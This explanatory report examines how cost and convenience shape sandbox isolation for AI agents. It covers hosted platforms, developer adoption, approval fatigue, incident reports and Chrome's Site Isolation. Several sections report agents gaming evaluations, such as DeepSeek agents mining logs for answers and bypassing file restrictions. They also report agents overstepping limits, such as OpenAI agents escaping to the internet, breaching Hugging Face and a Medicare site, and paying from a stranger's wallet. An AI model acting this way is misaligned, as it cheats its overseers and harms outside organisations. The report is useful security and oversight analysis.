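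Docker couldn't use Firecracker because Firecracker runs only on Linux, and many developers run agents on Macs or Windows computers. Docker worried that workarounds would make its sandboxes slow or unreliable and that users would then run agents directly on their own machines. In its words, "if the sandbox is slow, developers skip it." So Docker took on the large project of writing a new virtual machine monitor that uses the virtualization built into each operating system.

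Docker therefore faced pressure toward weaker isolation and tried to make strong isolation faster instead. It promises fast starts but doesn't publish a start time, so it is unclear how well it succeeded. According to another article on Docker's website, Firecracker's figures of 125 milliseconds and 5 MB don't apply to Docker's software, and microVMs are light enough to start in seconds. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter in a long coding session.

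Docker's decision is also weaker evidence about cost than it looks. The agent has to run containers, and a container was unsuitable for that, so the stronger boundary was more useful as well.

### Agent Substrate and idle agents

Google has focused on the time agents spend waiting for a model, an outside service or a person, which its *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) estimates can take up 90–95% of an interactive session. With ordinary Kubernetes, an operator can either keep every agent's container running, which Google considers unsustainable with 10,000 active users, or shut each container down and rebuild it on demand, which can take more than 20 seconds.

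Google's first product for this problem, Agent Sandbox, combines snapshots with a warm pool. Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that it can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. To keep the pool small, Google refills it from suspended virtual machines, which cost much less than active ones.

Royal and Hockin also introduced Agent Substrate, which separates an agent's saved state from the machine that runs it. It works as follows:

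1. A request arrives for a suspended agent, and a proxy holds the request.
2. A controller assigns the agent to a free worker, which is a place to run in a pool that many agents share.
3. The worker restores the agent's memory and files from a snapshot, and the agent continues where it stopped, in under 500 milliseconds.
4. When the agent finishes its turn, the system saves a new snapshot and frees the worker.

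In a demonstration, Agent Substrate ran about 250 simple programs on 8 workers. This works only if each program is active no more than about 3% of the time (8 ÷ 250). Agents that wait 90–95% of the time would need one worker for every 10 to 20 agents, and more workers if many agents became active at once.

The savings are still large, and they don't require a weaker boundary. Google calls ordinary containers an unacceptable risk on machines that several customers share, and Agent Substrate runs each agent in gVisor or a microVM. The shared pool adds a smaller risk, because an agent that escaped into its worker might be able to attack the next agent there. Snapshots also preserve any damage a hidden instruction has caused to an agent's files.

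A user's breaks are harder to plan for than the wait for a model's response. *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Royal as saying that a user who leaves for coffee may return in five minutes or five days. Google Cloud recommends warm sandboxes for coding assistants that must respond within a second, and suspension for background agents that can take a few seconds to start. Both options change how soon a sandbox is ready without changing its isolation boundary.

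Agent Substrate is too new for anyone to know how well this works for customers. In August 2026, its developers said it was not ready for production. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) announced version 1.0 and its general release on Google's Kubernetes service in November.

### Default boundaries in agent sandboxes

The table lists the isolation boundaries of nine products that run agents' code. Most of the information comes from the products' makers. The Modal entry comes from the gVisor developers, and the E2B and Daytona entries come from the outside comparisons cited earlier. Each date is when the product was described or launched.

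| Product | Default boundary | Other options | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | Not stated | 2026 |
| Cloudflare Dynamic Workers | V8 isolate | Containers, as a separate product | March 2026 |
| Modal | gVisor | Not stated | October 2026 |
| Google's Agent Sandbox | gVisor | Kata Containers | May 2026 |
| Google's Agent Substrate | gVisor or microVM | Operator chooses | November 2026 |
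| Google Cloud Run | gVisor or microVM, plus a hardware-backed layer | Extra sandbox for AI-written code | December 2026 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | Already a microVM | 2026 |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM | Already a microVM | June 2026 |
| Docker Sandboxes | Docker's own microVM | Already a microVM | April 2026 |

Seven of the nine platforms use gVisor or a microVM by default, and only Daytona relies on an ordinary container. Competition on speed therefore does not appear to have pushed the whole market toward weak isolation. However, Daytona beat E2B on both of ComputeSDK's leaderboards, so a provider may still gain some business from lighter isolation.

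The table doesn't show how many agents run on each product or in ordinary containers that teams set up themselves. Perot and Chen describe a large "middle" of the industry that would benefit from gVisor but doesn't know about it, dismisses it as slow, or lacks the staff to set it up. They argue that these teams would adopt a cheap, ready-made option if their cloud provider offered one.

### DeepSeek's sandboxes for training

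AI laboratories run huge numbers of agents to train and test their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in sandboxes, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built for this work. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 at once. It can create more than 5,000 sandboxes a second, and the largest jobs request about 32,000.

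Researchers choose among four types of sandbox:

- FnCall handles short tasks that don't need to keep any files, such as compiling a program. It runs them in existing containers, which it reuses after a best-effort cleanup.
- Containers handle most software engineering and general tool use.
- Firecracker microVMs handle security exercises and other work that needs a stronger boundary.
- Full virtual machines handle work that needs another operating system, such as Android, or a graphical display.

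Huang and colleagues explain that containers are the main choice for software tasks because they start quickly, fit in large numbers on one machine and run the Linux programs that most code repositories need. MicroVMs use more memory and start more slowly. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. At 800 microVMs per machine, 380,000 sandboxes would need 475 machines, about three times as many as the unit has.

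The real difference is probably smaller. Neither figure is a hard limit, and in a one-day sample the peaks on one machine were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. Better software also reduces the memory that microVMs need. Letting microVMs share one copy of common files, instead of each keeping its own, cut peak memory use by 40%, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

DeepSeek's containers also have an extra layer of protection because they run inside ordinary virtual machines. Code that escapes from a container can reach the other containers in the same virtual machine, but it must still escape the virtual machine to reach the physical machine.

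Start-up time depended heavily on how containers got their files. Huang and colleagues launched 8,192 containers across ten machines for a real evaluation job. It took more than an hour when the machines first downloaded each complete image, and about 35 minutes when containers fetched files only as needed, which was as fast as having every file on the machine in advance. In a sample of images for five programming languages, containers read only 4% to 13% of the data, so most of each full download was unnecessary. As in *Readie*, changing how files were downloaded saved a lot of time without changing the isolation boundary.

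### When the operator is its own customer

DeepSeek pays for these sandboxes and bears most of the damage when one fails. Its own loss, L in the decision rule c < Δp × L, is therefore close to the total loss, at least for failures that stay inside its systems. Containers may be the right choice for most of its tasks.

AWS disabled simultaneous multithreading because one customer could exploit it to spy on another's programs. DeepSeek uses it, and keeps unrelated programs off the same core only when a task is sensitive to delay. It does this to keep those tasks fast, since it has little reason to fear that secrets will leak between its own training runs.

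DeepSeek has reason to fear cheating, because a model that finds the answers to a test gets a high score without doing the work, and training then rewards the cheating. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched log files for leftover answers and tried to forge requests to the sandbox's control software. After DeepSeek restricted access to the logs, one agent tried to get around the restriction with a system call that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

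Other agents caused damage by accident. One searched the whole file system, read a special kernel-provided file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Containers share a kernel, so such a crash can also ruin other tasks. DeepSeek responded to the cheating with stricter rules on files and network connections, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are not a general defense against kernel bugs.

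Unlike the customer of a hosted service, DeepSeek can see these failures and work out how much damage they do, which should make it better at judging when a microVM is worth the memory. But incentives inside a company are imperfect too, because the researcher who starts a job picks the type of sandbox, and a crash may ruin a colleague's run rather than their own. Some harm can also reach outsiders, because agents looking for answers scan networks and use public package services.

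Other companies in a similar position have chosen stronger isolation. Tencent adapted gVisor for training coding agents, and Perot and Chen say that nearly all large technology companies use gVisor internally for work such as reinforcement learning and running code snippets. DeepSeek therefore had other affordable options, even at a very large scale.

### Which choices fit the claim

DeepSeek's example best supports the claim that cost pushes agents toward weaker isolation, since its researchers cite density and start-up speed as reasons for using containers. Cloudflare's example partly supports it, because the company accepted a weaker boundary to gain speed and save memory, but the same choice removes the temptation to reuse sandboxes.

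AWS is the strongest counterexample to the claim that performance and cost pressure lead to weaker isolation. It was under intense pressure to fit more programs on each machine, and it could do that only by isolating them well enough to run different customers' programs together. Google also went against the claim when it refused to rely on ordinary containers to separate customers, as did Docker when it chose to build a faster microVM.

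Companies that run customers' code seem to save money mainly by weakening isolation between workloads of the same customer. Lambda reuses a microVM for calls to the same function, and Cloud Run lets a customer's containers share an instance. This matches the prediction that isolation is weaker where the platform bears less of the loss. An agent company that builds on these services is strongly isolated from their other customers, but it can still leave its own users poorly isolated from each other.

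These examples probably make the industry look safer than it is. Companies that are proud of their isolation publish papers and blog posts about it, while a start-up that runs its users' agents in one shared container has little reason to announce it.

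## Whether developers sandbox their own agents

Developers who run agents on their own laptops choose the isolation boundary, set it up and bear much of the loss if it fails. Even so, in a survey that Prasakis published in October 2026, only 26 of 68 coding-agent users said they were using a sandbox. Among those who had tried one, fewer complained about slowness than about setting it up and getting their usual tools to work inside it.

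### The SideKernel survey

Prasakis ran the survey for a course project at Georgia Tech, to find out what SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, should make easier. Eighty people filled in an online questionnaire, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those, 26 currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. The 35 could pick more than one reason for this from a list.

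| Reason for never using a sandbox | People (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| Benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

The decision rule c < Δp × L assumes that people compare the cost of isolation with its benefit. Most of these 35 people had never made the comparison. The 7 who had given up on sandboxes were in a better position to make it, and 6 of them said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Altogether, 15 of the 42 people without a sandbox gave the reason Herley's argument predicts, while 21 had never thought about the question. Easier sandboxes might persuade the first group, but the second would probably use one only if it were on by default.

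The 33 current and former users also chose from a list of difficulties. Eight picked networking, for example getting the laptop's browser to open a page that the agent serves from inside the sandbox. Eight picked having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and seven picked sharing files with the sandbox. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

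These numbers are rough. Prasakis recruited people through personal contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be well below 38%. Even if the 68 people had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Prasakis also wrote the list of difficulties while planning a product to solve them, and people tend to pick from the options in front of them.

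The survey may also have undercounted sandbox use. Seven people said they had never used a sandbox but relied on the one built into their agent. Counting them as users would raise adoption to 33 of 68, or 49%. But some of the seven may have been wrong to think they were protected, because 59 of the 68 people used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off by default. Others used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, and may have had one without knowing it.

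### Where the effort comes from

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a web page and wants to look at it. Without a sandbox, the agent starts a web server and the developer opens the page in a browser. In three of the microVM sandboxes that Prasakis tested on a Mac, this works only if the developer specified the server's network port before starting the sandbox. Otherwise, they have to restart the sandbox.

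Prasakis checked five products for 23 everyday abilities of this kind, such as pasting a screenshot into the agent's session or keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each had 19 built in, and the other three had 12 each. A sixth product didn't run on either of two Macs. SideKernel's high score isn't surprising, since Prasakis developed it and chose the tests. But all five products use microVMs, so the differences in their scores come from product design, not isolation strength.

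Some difficulties come from the isolation boundary itself. SideKernel runs Linux inside its microVM, so an agent there can't test a native Mac application. An agent sandboxed with Apple's Seatbelt can, because its code still runs on macOS. Mac developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer Seatbelt that a faster microVM wouldn't remove.

Making a sandbox more convenient can also make it less isolated. SideKernel automatically shares the current project folder with the agent, which can then read, change or destroy anything there. It also makes every port that opens inside the sandbox available on the laptop, so a hostile agent could expose a malicious service to the user. Prasakis lists both as risks accepted for usability. These features don't weaken the microVM itself, but they let the agent reach more without breaking out of it.

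Anthropic made a similar trade with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the program that controls the agent outside and kept only code execution inside, a change it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved out the local programs that connect the agent to other software, partly because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them.

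Companies that wanted to use Cowork complained that their security software, which watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterward but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. For these customers, stronger isolation made one part of their security worse, an effect that start-up benchmarks don't measure.

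### What coding agents do when first installed

If many developers never consider a sandbox, whether they have one depends largely on the agent's default settings. The table compares three coding agents, using Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* from August.

| Agent | Sandbox at first launch | Boundary | How to change it |
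|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux, none when run directly on Windows | One command opens a panel that turns it on |
| Codex | On, with no network access for commands and writing limited to the project folder | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and a system-call filter on Linux, OpenAI's own sandbox on Windows | A menu choice or one command-line option turns it off |
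| Gemini CLI | Off for the program as a whole | Seatbelt, a container, gVisor or a Windows sandbox | A command-line option or setting turns it on |

Claude Code and Codex use the same sandboxing mechanism on macOS and nearly the same one on Linux, so start-up time and memory can't explain why one company turns the sandbox on and the other leaves it off. Maintenance is a more likely reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

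None of the three agents runs in a microVM by default, so a developer who wants one has to install something extra, such as Docker Sandboxes. A policy sandbox lets the agent use the tools already on the laptop, but it relies on the host's kernel. Even with their usual sandboxes on, these agents have weaker isolation than most of the hosted products in the previous section have by default.

A sandbox's rules matter as much as its type. When a Gemini CLI user turns on Seatbelt, the default rules limit where the agent can write but let it read most files and use the network. An agent following a hidden instruction could still read the user's access keys and send them to an attacker. Codex's default settings would block the sending unless the user approved it. Gemini CLI also supports gVisor, which Google calls the tool's strongest isolation option, but the user has to install it, configure Docker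 to use it and select it by name.

In June 2026, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to people on its free and consumer plans and directed them to Antigravity CLI, as Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* explains. Organizations with enterprise licenses and customers with paid access keys kept Gemini CLI, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

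Other popular agents also leave much of the decision about isolation to the user. According to its documentation, OpenClaw has a built-in Docker sandbox, but it is off by default, and the agent's tools run directly on the host machine until the user turns it on. Cursor, an AI code editor, has an "auto-run" setting that lets the agent act without waiting for approval. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists equivalent switches in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. These switches don't always remove the sandbox. OpenAI lets Codex users turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, or turn off both with a single option labeled as dangerous.

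When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands that the agent runs, but not the agent's own file-editing tools, which follow separate permission rules. On Linux, the sandbox needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a new security profile. If the sandbox can't start because something is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting to prevent this.

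Claude Code can also retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Anthropic added this for tools that don't work under the sandbox's restrictions. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user first, but an existing rule that approves the command also approves the retry. A developer who once wrote a rule to allow all Python commands may therefore have Python scripts run outside the sandbox without being asked again. Users can turn off the retry, but more commands will then fail.

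### Approval fatigue

Without a sandbox, the main protection against a coding agent's mistakes is often the user's approval. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval for each edit, command and network connection. A developer might see dozens of these requests in a day, nearly all for harmless commands such as running a test, and after approving so many is likely to approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic noticed this problem within weeks and calls it approval fatigue.

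Users approved about 93% of requests by Anthropic's count in May 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the rate at 97%. Most of the commands deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

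An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

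The testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own laptops, because they worked in a prepared environment where none of their own files were at risk. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also paid for the study and used it to justify a new product setting. Still, more than six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so permission requests look like a poor substitute for an isolation boundary.

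Unlike Prasakis's survey, which relies mostly on self-reports, Anthropic's usage data record what people do. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Some 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Many of those rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in effect approves almost any action, because an agent can write a script to perform it.

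The data cover only Claude Code and measure permission checks, not isolation. A session with the checks off may be running inside a container or microVM. Docker turns off permission requests by default in its sandboxes, reasoning that the microVM provides the protection. So fewer than a quarter of sessions must have neither checks nor isolation, unless people also remove protections after a session starts.

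Users who approve everything can still be supervising the agent in a different way. Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. They watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong. This can catch an agent that gradually goes wrong, but a command that uploads an access key may finish before anyone reacts.

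### When isolation saves time

Since a sandbox limits the damage a command can do, the agent can run more commands without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. A developer who had been answering those requests might save more time than the sandbox takes to maintain, and would then benefit from it even without any risk of attack.

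Whether the sandbox saves time depends on how the developer handled approval requests before. Suppose a developer gets 50 requests a day and spends 10 seconds on each. The sandbox removes 84% of them, or 42, which saves 7 minutes a day. If fixing tools that the sandbox breaks takes 5 minutes a day, the developer saves 2 minutes a day overall and recovers two hours of setup work in 60 working days. All the numbers in this example are invented except the 84%.

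A developer who approves each request in one second saves only 42 seconds a day by using a sandbox and loses more than 4 minutes overall. One who has turned the requests off saves nothing and loses the full 5 minutes. Developers who monitor their agents least therefore have the least time to gain from a sandbox, even though they most need its protection.

Companies can also cut interruptions without isolating the agent. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions and sorts them into safe and risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. One customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing engineers to turn off the checks entirely.

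Auto mode is a big improvement on having a tired user approve commands, but it isn't an isolation boundary. If the classifier misses a dangerous command and the sandbox is off, the command runs with all the user's permissions. Auto mode also makes the sandbox less useful as a convenience, because it already removes most of the permission requests that the sandbox would have removed. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

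Codex has a similar automatic reviewer, but OpenAI uses it only for actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or connecting to the network. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder. It warns against approving every Python command, because such a broad rule can remove the sandbox's protection. Developers who follow this advice get fewer interruptions and still keep most of the agent's commands inside the sandbox.

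## What incident reports show about isolation

For an incident to support the claim that cost pressure weakens isolation, weak isolation must have contributed to the harm, and speed or cost must have been a reason for the weak isolation. The second condition needs evidence from the operator or an investigator, because almost any weak sandbox looks like a way to save money or time in hindsight. In most of the cases below, open network connections and shared services mattered more than the strength of the sandbox boundary. Operators cited usefulness and reliability as the reasons for their setups.

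### Azure Container Instances

In September 2021, the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's service for running customers' containers. Its researchers had escaped from their own container and could have taken control of other customers' containers in the same cluster. Microsoft fixed the flaw, said it had no sign that anyone had accessed customer data, and advised potentially affected customers to replace their credentials. Those customers would have borne much of the loss if a criminal had found the flaw first.

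Weak isolation clearly contributed to the attack. The service set up containers with an almost five-year-old version of runc with known escape vulnerabilities. Each customer had a separate virtual machine for their containers, but a program that escaped into that machine could obtain a credential that gave control of the whole cluster. A microVM around each container would probably have stopped the attack at its first step.

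An up-to-date runc would probably have stopped it too. Old versions of runc don't start containers noticeably faster than new ones, so the cause was more likely neglected maintenance than pressure for speed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each test ran in its own container without direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and many containers used the same login for it.

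According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents started leaving messages for each other in Artifactory. By the end of May, some had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. In early July, heavy use by the agents caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared login from new workloads and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

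Some of the agents searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, for the answers to their tests. They used credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed on the internet and exploited flaws in the company's own systems. Between July 10 and 13, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Unlike the crashes at DeepSeek, this failure also harmed another company. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials. OpenAI had to rebuild one of its research clusters after agents took it over. It also shut down the research model and delayed other training, but the incident didn't affect its customers' data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

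OpenAI blames a combination of unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes to the internet. In response, it required a microVM for every workload in that research environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and removed Artifactory.

The microVMs alone probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. On July 9, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their containers, and a stronger boundary might have stopped them. But other agents had already reached the internet in May and on July 8 by misusing a service they had permission to contact. One of the two agents that broke out still faced OpenAI's block on outgoing connections and got past it through Artifactory. A microVM connected to Artifactory would have left that route open.

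During the incident, an agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public without a login. The agent ran code inside the customer's container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal, which uses gVisor, told OpenAI that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way." Strong isolation kept the agent away from Modal's other customers, but it didn't stop the agent from attacking outsiders through the container's network connection.

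Better monitoring might have made the biggest difference. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the hacking tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

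### Agents that already had internet access

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

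Services Australia had to investigate and secure the site. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government now plans to create an AI safety regulator.

It is less clear whether the agent hacked the site. Albanese said it had found a way around repeated refusals. But Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived versions of the site directed visitors to a part that required no login. Government documents released in November show that Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That makes a real security flaw more likely, but the flaw could have been a badly configured login. In either case,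 the agent used an interface that was open to anyone on the internet, so a stronger boundary around its sandbox would have made no difference.

OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one from June, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. Cutting off network access was more relevant to these incidents than a stronger isolation boundary would have been.

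OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside organizations had similar problems when they tested models' hacking skills in July. One of them, the British government institute AISI, had given its agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission, and the others involved another company's models. AISI thinks one cause may have been that it never explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

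Irregular, a security-testing company, meant to keep its agents offline, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In one test, the target's invented name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. The break-in harmed the site's owner, and Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards. Running the agents in a microVM would not have prevented the break-in if the microVM had been configured with the same connection.

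### The cases by cause

Some cases had more than one cause, so they appear more than once in the table.

| Cause | Cases | Would a stronger boundary have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Azure Container Instances, Hugging Face | Probably for Azure, probably not for Hugging Face |
| Excess credentials | Azure's cluster credential, OpenAI's shared login | Only for Azure, where the code had to escape first |
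| Open network access | Medicare, hospital data, cryptocurrency wallet, AISI | No |
| Misconfiguration | Irregular | No |
| No sandbox | None of these cases | Not applicable |

The last row is probably empty more because incidents go unpublicized than because they are rare. Most of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey said they weren't using a sandbox. If one of their agents deletes a week's work, the developer has little reason to publish a report and may not think of it as a security incident.

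None of these cases provides good evidence that speed or cost weakened the isolation. OpenAI says its network controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time, because some tasks needed web pages or software packages. It routed package downloads through Artifactory partly to reduce direct contact with the internet and partly for reliability. AISI wanted realistic tests, and Irregular made a mistake.

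The OpenAI incident doesn't count as support for the claim, because neither OpenAI nor an investigator has said that saving time or money influenced the company's decisions. Cost pressure may have played a part, since separate logins for each workload would have taken more work to manage than a shared one, and restarting the tests on July 7 could suggest a tight schedule. But OpenAI says it responded slowly because the leaders handling the outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

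### Why the reports cannot supply a breach probability

The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites, which it had not previously made public. A day earlier, researchers had reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, outside researchers found more undisclosed cases, including attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026).

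By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Three weeks later, it had published 19 incidents. One incident can affect many organizations, so the number of published incidents can't be used as a count of affected organizations.

Operators also find some incidents late. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. A company that doesn't review its old records may never discover a similar breach.

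Near misses are even less likely to become public. On May 8, an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. OpenAI described the attempt in its report on the Hugging Face incident, but that report would not exist if later agents had also failed.

Even a complete list of breaches wouldn't show how likely a breach is without a count of the deployments that ran safely. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs. If there were 2 billion, the 19 published incidents amount to about one in every 100 million runs, yet OpenAI still had at least one incident in 2026. Neither that rate nor OpenAI's record for the year would help a small company that runs a few thousand tasks a month estimate its own risk.

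The risk also varies widely with the task and the model's instructions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its commercial products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the test. Incident rates from laboratory tests could therefore greatly overstate the danger in an ordinary deployment.

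To apply the decision rule, a team needs to know how much a stronger boundary would reduce its yearly probability of a breach. Suppose the probability would fall from 2% to 0.5%, as in the illustrative example. Researchers would need to follow about 850 teams with each boundary for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would expect about 17 breaches in the group with the weaker boundary and 4 in the other. The two groups would also have to be similar in other ways, because a company with valuable data may both buy stronger isolation and attract more attacks.

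## What happened when stronger isolation became cheaper or automatic

If overhead is what keeps teams from using stronger isolation, they should adopt it once the overhead is low or the isolation becomes automatic. Changes in Chrome, Kubernetes and Linux test this. Google turned on stronger isolation for nearly all desktop Chrome users. Kubernetes made a low-overhead protection easier to request but never made it the default. Linux turned on high-overhead protections but let users turn them off. Only Chrome has good usage figures, but together the cases suggest that the default setting matters at least as much as the overhead.

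### Chrome's Site Isolation

A web page often contains material from other websites, such as an advertisement in a frame. Until 2018, Chrome could run the page and the frame in the same process, where only the browser's code stopped one site from reading the other's data. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) explains that the Spectre attacks, disclosed that January, might let hostile code get around this protection and read any memory in its own process, so a malicious advertisement could steal a password from the page around it. Site Isolation gives each website its own process, which the operating system keeps separate from the others.

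In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) measured the feature's overhead for ordinary users by comparing equal-sized groups of Windows users with and without it over two weeks in October 2018.

| | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 9% |
| Time until a page starts to appear, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2% |
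| The same, when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28% |

Chrome's engineers had worked to reduce this overhead. The browser starts a new process while it waits for the network, keeps one spare process ready, and lets tabs from the same site share a process when memory runs short. Going back or forward slowed down the most because those pages often load from the computer's own storage, so there is no network wait during which to start the new process.

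Google accepted Site Isolation's extra memory use partly because the alternatives were worse. Browser makers had first tried to make Spectre harder to exploit by giving web pages less precise clocks, which disrupted applications such as AutoCAD. They also changed how browsers compile JavaScript, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants of the attack. With Site Isolation on, Chrome could restore the clocks and drop the compiler changes, which recovered some of the lost speed.

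Companies could turn on Site Isolation as an experimental option from Chrome 63. In Chrome 67, Google turned it on for 99% of desktop users and left it off for 1% as a comparison. It now covers all desktop users, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, though they can still turn it off through a setting marked "not recommended". Reports of bugs that let one website read another's data fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after. Those numbers are small, and some bug hunters may have switched to looking for other kinds of flaws.

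Google isolated fewer sites on phones. Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced that Chrome for Android would isolate only sites where users enter passwords, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. This used 3–5% more memory. Users who wanted every site isolated had to turn that on. Google has since added other sites that users log in to, but phones with less than 2 GB still get no Site Isolation, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*. The phones with the least memory therefore have the weakest isolation, as the theory predicts. Chrome on iPhones also lacks Site Isolation, but that is because the browser engine it uses there doesn't support it.

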